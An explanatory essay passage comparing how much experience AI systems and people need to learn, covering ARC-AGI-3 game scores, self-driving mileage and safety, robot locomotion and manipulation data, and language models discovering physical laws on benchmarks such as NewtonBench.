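The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press one of a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nothing happens between turns. Models are told only that they are playing a game and should try to win. The designers used no letters, numbers, familiar pictures or conventions such as green for "go". Players can still use general expectations about objects, space, gravity and goals, as they could in Dubey and colleagues' version with plain blocks.

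For each completed level, the score is

S = (h/a)²

where a is the number of actions the model took and h is the human baseline. Taking twice as many actions as the baseline gives 25 percent, and taking ten times as many gives 1 percent. The maximum for one level is 115 percent, but a whole game cannot score more than 100. Later levels count for more. To save money, the foundation stops a model when it has used five times the baseline on a level.

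The total therefore combines speed with the number of levels completed. A score of 62.7 percent could mean that a model finished every level using 26 percent more actions than people did, or that it matched people on some levels and failed the rest.

About ten members of the public tried each game, only once, and the foundation kept the games that at least two of them finished. That is what the foundation means when it says people can solve 100 percent of the games, but the typical person can't solve them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the public games, which are the easier ones, and people finished the game in 145 of them (42 percent).

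The human baseline was originally the second-best player on each level. ARC Prize found that this gave luck too much influence, since one early choice could rule out the shortest solution. By 20 April 2026 it had changed the baseline to the median player among those who completed the level. If five people completed a level, for example, the baseline moved from second place to third. ARC Prize also raised the maximum score for a level from 100 to 115 percent, so that a good player could make up for one weak level. Together, the changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point at the time. The median is an easier standard than second place, but on hard levels it reflects the minority who finished, not the typical participant.

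### From below 1 percent to 100

In March 2026, all the leading models scored below 1 percent. These are some of the scores from ARC Prize's *Results* and the foundation's other reports:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra, standard setup | 62.7% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's context management | 99.9% |
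| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.1% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.0% |

The early failures came more from misinterpreting what was happening than from failing to notice it. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays and records of the models' reasoning. Models often saw that a key rotated an object but failed to work out why that mattered. They also mistook new games for Tetris, Breakout or other familiar ones and wasted actions on the wrong rules, much as the princess misled people. In one game, Opus 4.7 finished the first level with the mistaken theory that clicking moved its character. It kept this theory on the second level and got stuck.

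Claude Opus 5 did much better in July. The Decoder reported that it translated games into algebra and wrote its own equations for reflections, which ARC Prize had not seen a model do before. GPT-6 Astra went further in September. ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model made compact notes on where objects were, what each control did and which moves it planned. These notes are also a world model, but GPT-6 Astra writes them in its own shorthand during the game, whereas DreamerV3 stores its world model in its weights.

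GPT-6 Astra's two scores come from different ways of managing memory. In the standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it writes in its replies. OpenAI's setup also preserves its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations. The model scored 96.7 percent with OpenAI's setup, even at the lowest reasoning setting, compared with 35.2 percent with the standard one. The standard setup is useful for comparing models from different companies, but the higher score is the fairer comparison with people, because they don't forget their reasoning after every move.

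With OpenAI's setup and the highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. This run scored 98.6 percent overall. The 99.9 percent score came from a run with a lower reasoning setting. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has worked out the rules, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. The organization had expected models to keep needing more actions than people even after they could solve the games.

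The models were expensive to run. The 99.9 percent run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games, and the best run with the standard setup cost $26,098. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game they finished. Specially built systems can be cheaper. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a system that used a world model written as a program and scored 100 percent on the public games in July for $2,986. The score is self-reported, and developers can study the public games in advance.

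### How far the result goes

ARC-AGI-3 games are deterministic, which makes them quicker to learn. An action always has the same effect in the same situation, so a player may need to see it only once. If the effect varied by chance, the player would have to repeat the action many times to be confident of the rule. The games also have definite goals and a small set of possible actions. For these reasons, ARC Prize says that the games do not represent the complexity of the real world and that solving them does not prove human-level general intelligence.

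Practice on similar games could also explain some of the rise. The foundation believes that leading models had trained on many puzzles like those in the two earlier ARC-AGI tests, whether or not their developers intended it. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, for example, used the correct colour for each number in a puzzle although nobody had told it the code. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation kept 110 of the games private and made them deliberately different from the public ones. OpenAI says in *GPT-6 Astra* that the two settings it changed for the test do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3, but this doesn't rule out training on similar games.

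Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, scored only 2.8 percent in October, though it scored 89 percent on the first ARC-AGI test. Large models may be much better at working out new rules, or their developers may have given them more practice at it, and other models' scores don't show which.

Even a lot of practice on similar games would not have given GPT-6 Astra the rules of the private ones, which it still had to discover within a small number of actions. Such practice would increase the total experience behind its skill, while the marginal experience for each new game stayed low. People also come to the test with years of experience of games and puzzles, so the result shows that a heavily trained model can match people on marginal experience in this kind of game.

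Thinking probably accounts for most of the time a model spends on these games. The foundation designed the software to run at 1,000 frames a second or more, so the model hardly waits for the game. But each action depends on what happened after the last one, so the model has to take its turns in order. In the formula for learning time, e is tiny and T is close to r·c, so a model would finish sooner if it were faster or needed fewer turns. OpenAI's context management made runs about 3.7 times faster in total across the games and reasoning settings that ARC Prize compared.

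### Learning in context and learning that lasts

GPT-6 Astra learned these games in context, so it kept nothing afterwards unless someone saved its notes. The Atari agents store what they learn in their weights, so they can reuse it without notes, but they needed 100,000 decisions per game to reach their scores. Some ARC-AGI-3 levels take people fewer than five actions, and others take about 50.

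The Atari agents started from random weights and played different games, so this comparison doesn't isolate the difference between the two kinds of learning. A better test would have one pretrained model learn the same new game in context and by fine-tuning, with the same number of actions for each. The fine-tuned model would then have to play without notes, and without getting worse at other tasks. Patel's estimate that models attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times during reinforcement learning suggests that fine-tuning would need many more samples than learning in context. But companies choose their training methods partly for cost and reliability, so the minimum number of attempts needed may be lower.

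A model could keep some of what it learns in context by saving notes. These should work well for ARC-AGI-3, where a few lines can describe the rules and the model has unlimited time to read them before each move. They would help less with Breakout, where the player needs practice to judge the path of a moving ball and react in time. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test this kind of skill because its games advance only when the player moves.

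## Learning to drive, to walk and to handle objects

Cars and robots have to practise in real time, and their mistakes can break things or injure people. Simulation avoids both problems, if what a machine learns there still works in the physical world.

### Driving

Patel estimates that a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, or 600 miles at an average of 30 miles an hour. By the end of June 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its software in control and a person supervising, according to the *Dissolving* essay.

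Waymo's total includes its regular taxi service, so much of it came after the cars could drive. Its mileage up to February 2023, when it had just passed a million driverless miles, is a better guide to how much experience the software needed. Waymo was then relying on data from tens of millions of miles it had driven on public roads over the previous decade and from tens of billions of miles in simulation (Waymo, 2023). The table uses 20 million and 20 billion as low estimates. Its last column counts all of a 16-year-old's waking hours, about 80,000, as driving practice at 30 miles an hour.

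| Driving experience | Miles | Ratio to 20 hours of practice | Ratio to 16 years awake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo on public roads by 2023 | 20 million | 33,000 | 8 |
| Waymo without a driver by June 2026 | 271 million | 450,000 | 110 |
| Tesla's fleet, supervised | 10 billion | 17 million | 4,200 |
| Waymo in simulation by 2023 | 20 billion | 33 million | 8,300 |

Patel writes that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times more data than a teenager, even if the teenager's 16 years of life count as data. That fits Tesla's fleet and Waymo's simulated miles, but Waymo's road driving up to 2023 was only about 8 times a teenager's whole waking life. Simulated miles, like the Atari agents' simulated play, are closer to thinking time than to data. But most of childhood has little to do with driving, so counting all of it makes the gap between teenagers and machines look smaller.

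Self-driving cars also have to meet a higher standard than a teenager does. Waymo compares the crashes it must report to US regulators with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same areas, excluding freeways. Human drivers have about 0.21 crashes per million miles that kill or seriously injure someone, while Waymo's cars have about 0.01, or 95 percent fewer. For crashes with any injury, the rates are 3.77 for human drivers and 0.67 for Waymo. Waymo's cars have had only about 3 of the serious crashes, but 58 would be expected at the human rate, so chance is unlikely to explain more than a small part of the difference.

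Serious crashes are too rare for anyone to judge their risk from a learner's practice. At the human rate, someone driving 12,000 miles a year would have one about every 400 years. An examiner can pass a new driver after a short test because most people who passed it before went on to drive acceptably. A new machine has no such track record, so its developer has to establish one. If serious crashes happen at random at a rate of λ per million miles, the chance of driving n million miles without one is exp(−λn). At the human rate of λ = 0.21, this chance falls below 5 percent at about 14 million miles. A company would therefore need about 14 million miles without a serious crash to be reasonably confident that its cars have fewer of them than the average driver, even if the software learned nothing from those miles.

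The average driver has had a lot of practice, too. Someone who has driven 12,000 miles a year for 20 years has covered 240,000 miles, and 20 million miles is only about 80 times that. But people can drive in far more places. A licensed driver can rent a car in an unfamiliar town, while Waymo's figures cover five metropolitan areas. Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, adds that human operators log in remotely to guide Waymo's cars through unfamiliar situations.

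The main explanation in the *Dissolving* essay is that the car's computer is small. Tesla's Hardware 4 has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each. The brain has more than 3,000 times as many synapses. Tesla and Waymo can train large world models in data centres, but the network that steers has to fit on the car's computer, and a smaller network needs more data to reach a given error.

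The Chinchilla law gives a rough idea of how much this could explain. If a language model is trained on 100 times the compute-optimal amount of text, an infinitely large model would need at least 1/180 as much text to match it. If the same held for driving, Tesla's 10 billion miles would fall to just over 55 million, which is still more than 90,000 times a learner's practice.

Byrnes agrees that it is unfair to compare a teenager's 30 hours of driving practice with a company's training data, because the teenager also has a lifetime of experience. But he argues that even with equal experience, no known general-purpose learning algorithm would drive as well as a person. The algorithm would get 18 years of varied experience in virtual worlds, videos and books, then 30 hours in a real car. If one could learn to drive that well, he argues, somebody would already have used it, because training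 it this way would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have been doing.

The essay's author replies that some ideas are still missing, but that such a system might also be too big for a car. The author gives a 60 percent chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, with over 1,000 times the memory of Tesla's computer, could learn from about two years of varied driving to drive as well as a person. Two years of continuous driving is about 17,500 hours, which is far less than a fleet's experience but nearly 900 times a learner's practice.

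Nobody seems to have run Byrnes's experiment at full scale, so the absence of a success is weaker evidence than a failed attempt would be. Still, the companies had a strong incentive to look for a way to avoid a decade of road testing.

Safety, not the number of miles, makes learning to drive slow for a company. A thousand cars driving 12 hours a day at 30 miles an hour would cover 20 million miles in eight weeks, but no company can safely put a thousand untrained cars on the road. It has to start with a few supervised cars, fix what goes wrong and then expand, and each round depends on the one before. In the formula for learning time, safety keeps p low at first and r high.

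### Walking

Infants get far more practice at walking than learners get at driving. In *How Do You Learn to Walk?*, Adolph, Cole and colleagues (2012) observed 12- to 19-month-olds during free play and counted an average of 2,368 steps and 17 falls an hour. *Daily Quantity of Infant Leg Movement* puts the daily total at about 9,000 steps, which at that rate would take just under four hours and include about 65 falls. Over six months, that adds up to 1.6 million steps and nearly 12,000 falls. These totals leave out months of kicking, crawling and standing, and nobody knows how much of that practice an infant needs before taking a first step.

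New walkers fell about as often as experienced crawlers but covered more ground in less time. Adolph and colleagues suggest that this is why infants give up crawling, which they have mastered, for a skill they are still learning.

Infants' practice is also very varied. They stop and start, step sideways and backwards, and follow winding paths (Ossmy, 2024). *Variety Wins* used the recorded paths of 90 infants to train simulated soccer robots and concluded that the variety helps.

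A robot dog can learn to walk with much less practice. In 2022 Laura Smith, Ilya Kostrikov and Sergey Levine taught one to walk on real ground in about 20 minutes. An infant at play takes about 800 steps in that time and falls five or six times. That year, Philipp Wu and colleagues also used an earlier version of Dreamer to teach another robot dog to roll off its back, stand up and walk within an hour. When they started pushing it, the robot learned within 10 minutes to cope with the pushes. One Thing Better's *This Robot Dog Learned to Walk in One Hour* describes another robot dog that researchers built to study what animals learn from stumbling.

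These quick results relied on a lot of preparation. A robot dog has four legs and a finished body, while an infant has to balance on two legs and keeps growing. In the 20-minute experiment, the network only chose target angles for the joints, close to a standing pose, and a carefully tuned controller turned these into motor forces. The researchers also wrote a reward that scored the robot at every moment, so it didn't have to discover what counts as walking. The robot's task was to walk forwards, whereas infants learn to go wherever something interests them. So the comparison shows that a machine with a suitable body, controller and reward can learn a basic gait very quickly, but not that its learning algorithm is better than an infant's.

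Walking robots more often learn in simulation, which *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) calls their long-standing proving ground. In 2021 Nikita Rudin and colleagues ran thousands of simulated robots at once on a single graphics processor. Their network learned to walk on flat ground in under four minutes and on uneven ground in about 20, and it then worked on a real robot. Developers randomly vary the friction, weights and motor strengths in the simulator, because a network that can handle all of these variations has a good chance of handling the real robot too.

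Simulation suits walking because small errors rarely matter. If a foot slips a little, the robot can correct at the next step. Goldberg explains that handling objects is harder to simulate because it depends on changing contacts between edges and surfaces, slight bending of materials, and friction from microscopic roughness, all of which are extremely difficult to measure and model. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water, so a robot may do well in simulation and then fail with real objects.

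Simulation has become more useful for this kind of work since Goldberg wrote in August 2025. By November 2026, according to Docca, who writes for the chip company NVIDIA, researchers were using it to teach robots to align gears, connect cables and assemble small components. NVIDIA has also trained a model on billions of simulated grasps, and the model can use grippers that were not in its training data.

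### Demonstrations by the hour

Most robots that handle objects still learn largely from recorded examples. In teleoperation, a person moves a robot through a task by remote control while a computer records the camera images and the robot's joint positions. A network then learns to predict the person's actions from what the robot sensed, a method called behavioural cloning. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, points out that teleoperation is expensive because every hour of data takes an hour of a person's time and a robot's. Teleoperation is also clumsy, and often only a fraction of the recordings are good enough to use.

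Goldberg's estimate of the shortage of robot data is well known among roboticists. A person would need about 100,000 years to read or view all the text and images used to train a large vision-language model, whereas the largest teleoperation dataset he knew of held about one year of data. If robots collected one year of data per year, they would take 100,000 years to catch up.

The amount of data has grown quickly since then. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, from November 2025, describes a model trained on 270,000 hours (about 31 years) of people and robots handling objects. By April 2026, Generalist had more than 500,000 hours. It was adding roughly 60 years of data per year, and at that rate it would need about 1,600 years to reach 100,000 years of data. If the total instead kept doubling every five or six months, it would reach that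 amount in about five years. Neither number is a forecast, but the range shows how much Goldberg's 100,000 years depends on a constant rate of collection. It's unclear whether robots need as much data as language models do.

Companies have sped up data collection mainly by doing it without robots. Generalist gives people wearable devices that record what their hands do as they work. Xiaomi (2026) uses handheld grippers, and NVIDIA uses first-person video. The robotics company Physical Intelligence uses a mixture of sources. For its 2025 model π0.5, it had only about 400 hours of data from the type of mobile robot it tested, and added data from other robots and the web.

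| Model | Main data on handling objects | Hours | Ratio to 16 years awake |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | The same type of mobile robot | 400 | 0.005 |
| GR00T N1.7 (NVIDIA) | First-person video of people | 20,000 | 0.25 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | Handheld grippers, plus 7,200 hours of robot data | 100,000 | 1.3 |
| GEN-0 | Real-world work with objects | 270,000 | 3.4 |
| GEN-1 (Generalist) | Wearable devices | 500,000 | 6 |

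These ratios are much smaller than those for language, where a leading model trains on at least tens of thousands of times as many words as a child hears. People don't spend all their waking hours handling things, so the true ratios are higher, but even GEN-1 has probably had no more than a few dozen times a teenager's experience of handling things. Robots can't yet do everything a teenager's hands can, so it isn't clear how much data that would take.

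More data has brought steady improvement so far. For a GEN-0 model that Generalist had fine-tuned on a particular kind of work, the error in predicting the next movement followed

L(D) = (D_c/D)^α

where D is the number of recorded movement sequences in pretraining, and D_c and α are constants fitted to each kind of work. Generalist measured improvement on all 16 sets of tasks it tried. Models with 1 billion parameters soon stopped benefiting from more data, while those with 7 billion kept improving. Generalist compares this to the ossification that Hernandez and colleagues found in small language models.

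A model can predict movements well and still fail at a task, so Generalist also ran blind comparisons on real robots. More pretraining raised success rates in these tests too, even with only 5.6 hours of fine-tuning data, though the best results came with more than 550 hours. NVIDIA found that increasing its first-person video from 1,000 to 20,000 hours more than doubled the average rate of task completion. If each doubling took 20 times as much video, the next would take 400,000 hours.

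Collecting data takes much longer than processing it. Generalist's system can process 6.85 years of recordings in a day of training, so one pass over GEN-0's data takes between four and five days. Collecting the same data at 10,000 hours a week would take about six months. Having more people wear recording devices would therefore save much more time than using a faster computer.

GEN-1 is the closest thing so far to a test of Byrnes's argument. Its pretraining contained no robot data, so it had to adapt to each new task and to the robot's body using about one hour of robot practice data per task. It averaged a 99 percent success rate at servicing robot vacuum cleaners, folding boxes and packing phones. GEN-0 averaged 64 percent on these tasks, and a version without pretraining averaged 19 percent.

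So several lifetimes of general experience can reduce the practice needed for a new skill to about an hour, at least for simple tasks that a robot repeats hundreds of times. Generalist says that GEN-1 does not reach 99 percent success on every task it has tried. GEN-1 improved on GEN-0 partly through pretraining, but also by learning from its own attempts and using better training methods. Driving is a much harder test than folding boxes, where one failure in a hundred is good, because a car has to go millions of miles between serious mistakes.

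### One demonstration per task

Robots can learn some tasks from far less data if engineers build in the right assumptions. The usual methods need hundreds of demonstrations for each task. Google's Robotics Transformer 1, for example, used about 130,000 demonstrations for 744 tasks. In *Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day*, Dreczkowski, Vitiello and colleagues (2025) taught a robot arm 1,000 everyday tasks with one demonstration each. Recording them took 17 hours, or about a minute per task.

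Their method, MT3, splits a task into getting the hand into position and doing the work. It follows three steps:

1. It finds the stored demonstration that best matches the instruction and the shape and position of the object.
2. It works out how the object's position differs from the demonstration and moves the gripper to the matching starting point.
3. It replays the recorded movement exactly, without checking how it is going.

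In 2,200 trials, the robot succeeded 78 percent of the time on the 1,000 tasks and 68 percent on another 100 that involved unfamiliar objects. It succeeded more than 80 percent of the time on tasks such as wiping and stirring, where a small error does no harm. Plugs and small keys were difficult because they need millimetre precision. Soft things such as fabric and backpacks were also difficult, because they respond differently each time and the robot couldn't adjust once the replay had begun.

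MT3 avoids most of the learning that other methods have to do, because it uses geometry to adjust for new positions and then replays the demonstrated movement. It uses existing pretrained networks to find the object in the camera image, and the count of one demonstration excludes the data those networks were trained on. The researchers also tested MT3 only with one arm, a single interaction with each object, and tools that sat in the gripper the same way each time.

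In a smaller experiment, MT3 did better with three demonstrations per task than any of the alternatives did with 50. But its results levelled off as demonstrations accumulated, while a standard network that learned the whole movement kept improving. Dreczkowski and colleagues expect the standard network to overtake MT3 eventually, because MT3 can only copy one demonstration at a time and can't combine what several have in common. Like MT3's design, EMPA's built-in rules for video games sped up learning but made the system less general.

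### Unfamiliar tasks and homes

Robot models are beginning to combine skills in ways that nobody demonstrated. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports an attempt to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer. The company had collected no demonstrations of the task, and after a long search it found only two of its own recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, along with some outside data. When told only to cook the sweet potato, the robot made a few false starts and did part of the job. It did much better when a person talked it through each step. The company could then train a second model on those spoken instructions, so that the robot could do the task without the person's help. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* puts π0.7 at just under 5 billion parameters, which is small compared with leading language models.

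Generalist's next model, GEN-1.5, showed similar flexibility with tools. *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园, describes researchers teaching a robot to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush, then swapping the brush for a banana. The robot laid the banana flat against the table and swept with it.

Homes are a harder test than laboratories because every room and object can be new. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) describes tests of Helix 2.5, a model from the robot maker Figure, in which robots tried to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds in 30 homes they had never been in. They completed the whole task in 56 percent of trials, compared with 9 percent for the model without Figure's data on human behaviour.

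That is strong evidence that robots can learn from recordings of people, even though human hands move differently from robot hands. Physical Intelligence found a smaller effect. Adding video of people during fine-tuning roughly doubled performance in situations that only the video covered, according to eWeek's *The Robot Olympics Put Household Chores to the Test*. This worked once the model had trained on enough varied robot data, probably because the model had learned to represent human and robot movements in similar ways.

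Such transfer matters because there is so much video. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of it, but he doubts that robots can learn much from it, because it is very hard to recover precise three-dimensional movements from a flat picture. Wearable devices and handheld grippers avoid this problem by recording the movements directly. They can't use existing video, though, so somebody still has to do every task while wearing or holding one.

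Goldberg would rather get the data from robots doing paid work. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, combined machine learning with conventional engineering to build sorting machines. They have sorted more than 100 million parcels and collected 22 years of data in four years. The Robot Report describes a heated debate among roboticists over whether to focus on collecting data or on conventional engineering. Ambi's experience suggests that the engineering can also help collect data, at least when the job is narrow enough.

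### People at the controls

Patel notes that a person can learn to operate almost any humanoid robot or robot arm remotely within hours. This helps show whether a robot is limited by its body or its software. If a person can make a bed using only the robot's cameras, joints and motors, the hardware is good enough for that task. If the software then fails at the same task on the same robot, the problem is in the software.

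A robot's hardware may be adequate for a task even if a person operating it remotely fails, because remote operators usually can't feel what the robot is touching and have to cope with delays and a poor view. Software avoids some of these problems. GEN-1 can work faster than the people who demonstrated its tasks, and it folds a box in about 12 seconds, compared with 34 for earlier models. A remote operator's performance is therefore a minimum for what the hardware allows.

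Physical Intelligence compared people and software on the same robot. It had π0.7 fold shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms, although all the model's laundry data came from a smaller robot. The people who had recorded that data also tried the task, using the industrial arms for the first time. They had an average of 375 hours' experience operating robots remotely. π0.7 succeeded as often as they did, so on this task it adapted to an unfamiliar robot as well as experienced people did.

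However, the test covered only the first attempt. If Patel is right, the operators would get much better within hours, while π0.7 would need someone to collect more data and train it again. That process is getting shorter. In March 2026 Physical Intelligence reported a method that lets real robots learn by trial and error to do precise tasks faster after a few hours of practice.

Patel concludes that slow learning is the reason robots aren't already doing useful work everywhere. The evidence from remote operation supports this for tasks that an operator can do well, such as folding laundry, but is weaker for tasks that depend on touch. Dreczkowski and colleagues' robot had only a camera, which can't show how stiff or stretchy a backpack is before the robot pulls on it. A better learning algorithm could make more use of the camera's images, but the robot would still need touch sensors to feel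 the material as a person does.

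## Inferring a scientific law from observations

Some scientific discoveries have needed very few observations. On 1 January 1801 the astronomer Giuseppe Piazzi noticed a moving object, the dwarf planet Ceres. He followed it for 41 days before the sun's glare hid it. Ceres takes 4.6 years to go around the sun, so Piazzi had seen about 2.4 percent of its orbit. The mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss worked out the rest from three of Piazzi's sightings, and in December astronomers found Ceres close to where he had predicted.

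Three sightings were enough because Gauss already knew Newton's law of gravity. Without it, many different curves would have fitted the sightings. Under that law, a small body orbiting the sun follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus, and six numbers describe its motion. Two give the size and shape of the ellipse, three give its orientation in space, and one gives the body's place on it at a chosen moment. Each sighting gave two angles but no distance, so three sightings gave six measurements, enough to calculate the orbit.

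### Fitting a known law and finding a new one

Gauss was fitting a law, which means working out the unknown numbers in a formula whose form is known. Suppose an experimenter knows that the force between two bodies depends on their masses and the distance between them in this way:

F = C · m₁^a · m₂^b · r^c

Taking logarithms turns this into a sum with four unknowns: log C, a, b and c. Four well-chosen, error-free measurements are therefore enough to find them. They would give an answer even if the formula had the wrong form, so the experimenter would need a fifth to notice the mistake.

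To find a new law, the experimenter also has to search for the form of the equation. In principle, this doesn't have to take many measurements either. There are about 10 trillion ways to write a formula as a string of ten symbols from a set of 20, so about 43 bits of information could identify one of them. A measurement to six significant figures provides up to 20 bits, so three measurements could be enough if every formula predicted a different result.

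However, rival laws often predict nearly the same results. By the end of the nineteenth century, astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit was turning about 43 arcseconds (just over a hundredth of a degree) per century more than Newton's law predicted. Some reasonably suspected an undiscovered planet, which they named Vulcan, since a similar discrepancy had led astronomers to Neptune. Others suggested that gravity weakens with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. Einstein's general relativity, which describes gravity as the curvature of space and time, also predicts the extra 43 arcseconds.

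More observations of Mercury would have done little to show which explanation of its orbit was right. Astronomers ruled out Vulcan, the proposed planet, because they couldn't find it, and the altered exponent in Newton's law of gravity because it gave the wrong motion for the Moon. So when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, suggests that a superintelligence could have general relativity among its hypotheses after three video frames of a falling apple, he is talking about thinking of the law, not confirming it.

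Sometimes scientists cannot choose between two theories by measurement. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley found no sign of the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts that Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether and proposed that objects moving through it become shorter, which would cancel the expected signal. Einstein's special relativity explained the result without an ether. Lorentz's finished theory used the same equations and predicted the same measurements, so physicists had to choose between the two theories on other grounds, such as simplicity.

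### Predicting orbits without finding the force

Johannes Kepler discovered that planets move in ellipses from about 20 years of Tycho Brahe's observations. Newton later explained the ellipses with the force of gravity. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that had learned to predict orbits could also infer the force behind them.

The training data consisted of 10 million simulated solar systems, each recorded as a sequence of 1,000 positions at intervals of either a week or six months. A transformer with 109 million parameters made 25 passes over the resulting 20 billion tokens. Its predictions for new solar systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation (an R² above 0.9999).

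The researchers then fine-tuned the network to predict the gravitational force on a planet. If it had been using something like Newton's law, it should have needed few examples. They gave it 1 percent of the true forces in our solar system, and it predicted the rest badly. They also fine-tuned it on 10,000 solar systems and had a program search for a formula that matched its predictions. The search produced a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), where m₁ is a mass. The same procedure found Newton's law every time for a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

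The comparison is somewhat unfair to the network because only the comparison model had the masses as input. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but heavy and light bodies fall in the same way, so one can learn almost nothing about a planet's mass from its path. The missing masses can't be the whole explanation, though, because three of the five formulas also leave out distance.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word, so at the start of training the network's representations of neighbouring bins were no more alike than those of distant ones. Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up.

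What the network learned depended on how many past positions it could use. With the last 100, its internal activity encoded the dimensions of the ellipse with an R² of 0.998, and the force with about 0.9. With only the last two, the R² for force rose to 0.999. So the network that used 100 positions learned something like Kepler's account of the planets, which describes their orbits as ellipses, while the one that used two learned something like Newton's, which explains the orbits by force.

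Restricting the network to two positions built part of Newton's answer into it, because in Newtonian mechanics a planet's next position depends only on its current position and velocity. Liu and colleagues also gave every sun the same mass. If the masses had varied, as they did in the original study, two positions would not have been enough to work out the force. The network that used ellipses made better long-range predictions, so training it only to predict orbits did not favor a switch to forces. More simulated orbits of the same kind would probably not have changed that.

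### Choosing the experiments

Many scientists, unlike astronomers studying planets, can set up experiments in which rival laws predict different results. *NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can do this, using 324 tasks based on 12 laws of physics. The laws are altered so that models can't answer from memory. For example, gravity might weaken with the 1.5th power of distance instead of the square. The model sets the conditions of a simulated experiment, gets the result, and can run more experiments before it submits a formula. The formula must have the right form, but its constants don't have to be exact.

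GPT-5, the best of the 11 models tested, found 75.9 percent of the laws. It found 90.3 percent of the lightly altered laws when it could measure them directly, but only 40.3 percent of the most heavily altered laws when they were part of complex systems and it had to infer them from their indirect effects. Even a little measurement noise sharply lowered models' scores. Being able to run code helped weak models but could hurt strong ones, which tended to start fitting a guess too soon.

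Mandve and Fernando (2026), in *Explore, Then Commit*, counted the measurements that two older models made on medium-difficulty NewtonBench tasks, with and without a planning program. The program varies one input at a time, fits a power law like the one above, and then collects more measurements in batches of up to four. These are the results when the models could also run code:

| Model | Measurements alone | Laws found alone | Measurements with planner | Laws found with planner |
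|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 22.5 | 16.7% | 8.6 | 40.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 43.0 | 37.5% | 8.9 | 43.1% |

Without the planner, the models evidently gained little from their extra measurements. The planner's limit on batch size accounts for some of the reduction in measurements, and its automatic curve fitting helped with the analysis. Choosing measurements cleverly seems to have mattered less, since the models found about as many laws when the planner chose points at random as when it chose points where their hypotheses disagreed. The measurements had no noise, so a small number of them was more informative than it would be in a laboratory.

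Better use of the evidence can also raise the score without more experiments. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 243 NewtonBench attempts by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model. In 25.1 percent, the model made claims its own data did not support, in 16.9 percent it explored too narrow a range of laws, and in 15.7 percent it kept a hypothesis after recognising evidence against it. The researchers added software that records every hypothesis with the evidence for and against it, and has the model review the record before giving a final answer. With the same limit on experiments, the model's score rose from 46.6 to 60.9 percent.

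Research problems are harder than altered textbook laws. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents 118 problems from current science. Each has a simulator that follows a published formula with new terms added and includes noise based on the real data. GPT-6 found the complete law in 42 percent of tasks, the most of any model tested.

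Remembering the published formula helped the models recover that part of the law, but not the full law. On tasks where every model could recall the formula, they recovered that part 92 percent of the time on average, compared with 61 percent on tasks where none could. They found the full law 12 to 13 percent of the time in both cases. In a task based on the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how materials absorb light, all 14 models found the published formula, but none found the full law.

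Models also struggle with hidden causes. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann and Smith, 2026) describes 22 simulated worlds with invented physics, some of which contain invisible particles similar to dark matter. The strongest of 11 models passed only half of the worlds and consistently failed those with hidden structure.

The published results for NewtonBench and for Huang and colleagues' SciLaws-Bench cover only models, so they don't show how many experiments a physicist would need. Huang and colleagues do compare models with scientists indirectly, in a separate test where models look for formulas in existing scientific data. A score of 50 means a formula predicts new data as well as the best published one, and GPT-6 averaged 51.3. That is a strong result, but the researchers had favoured problems where the published laws left room for improvement.

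A formula can also predict well but be wrong about the science. One model's best-fitting formula for a nuclear physics problem included a resonance (a peak at a particular energy) that does not exist. When two models' formulas for the same problem differed in accuracy, the more accurate one met more of the scientific requirements only 53.6 percent of the time, counting ties as half.

### Causes from a handful of trials

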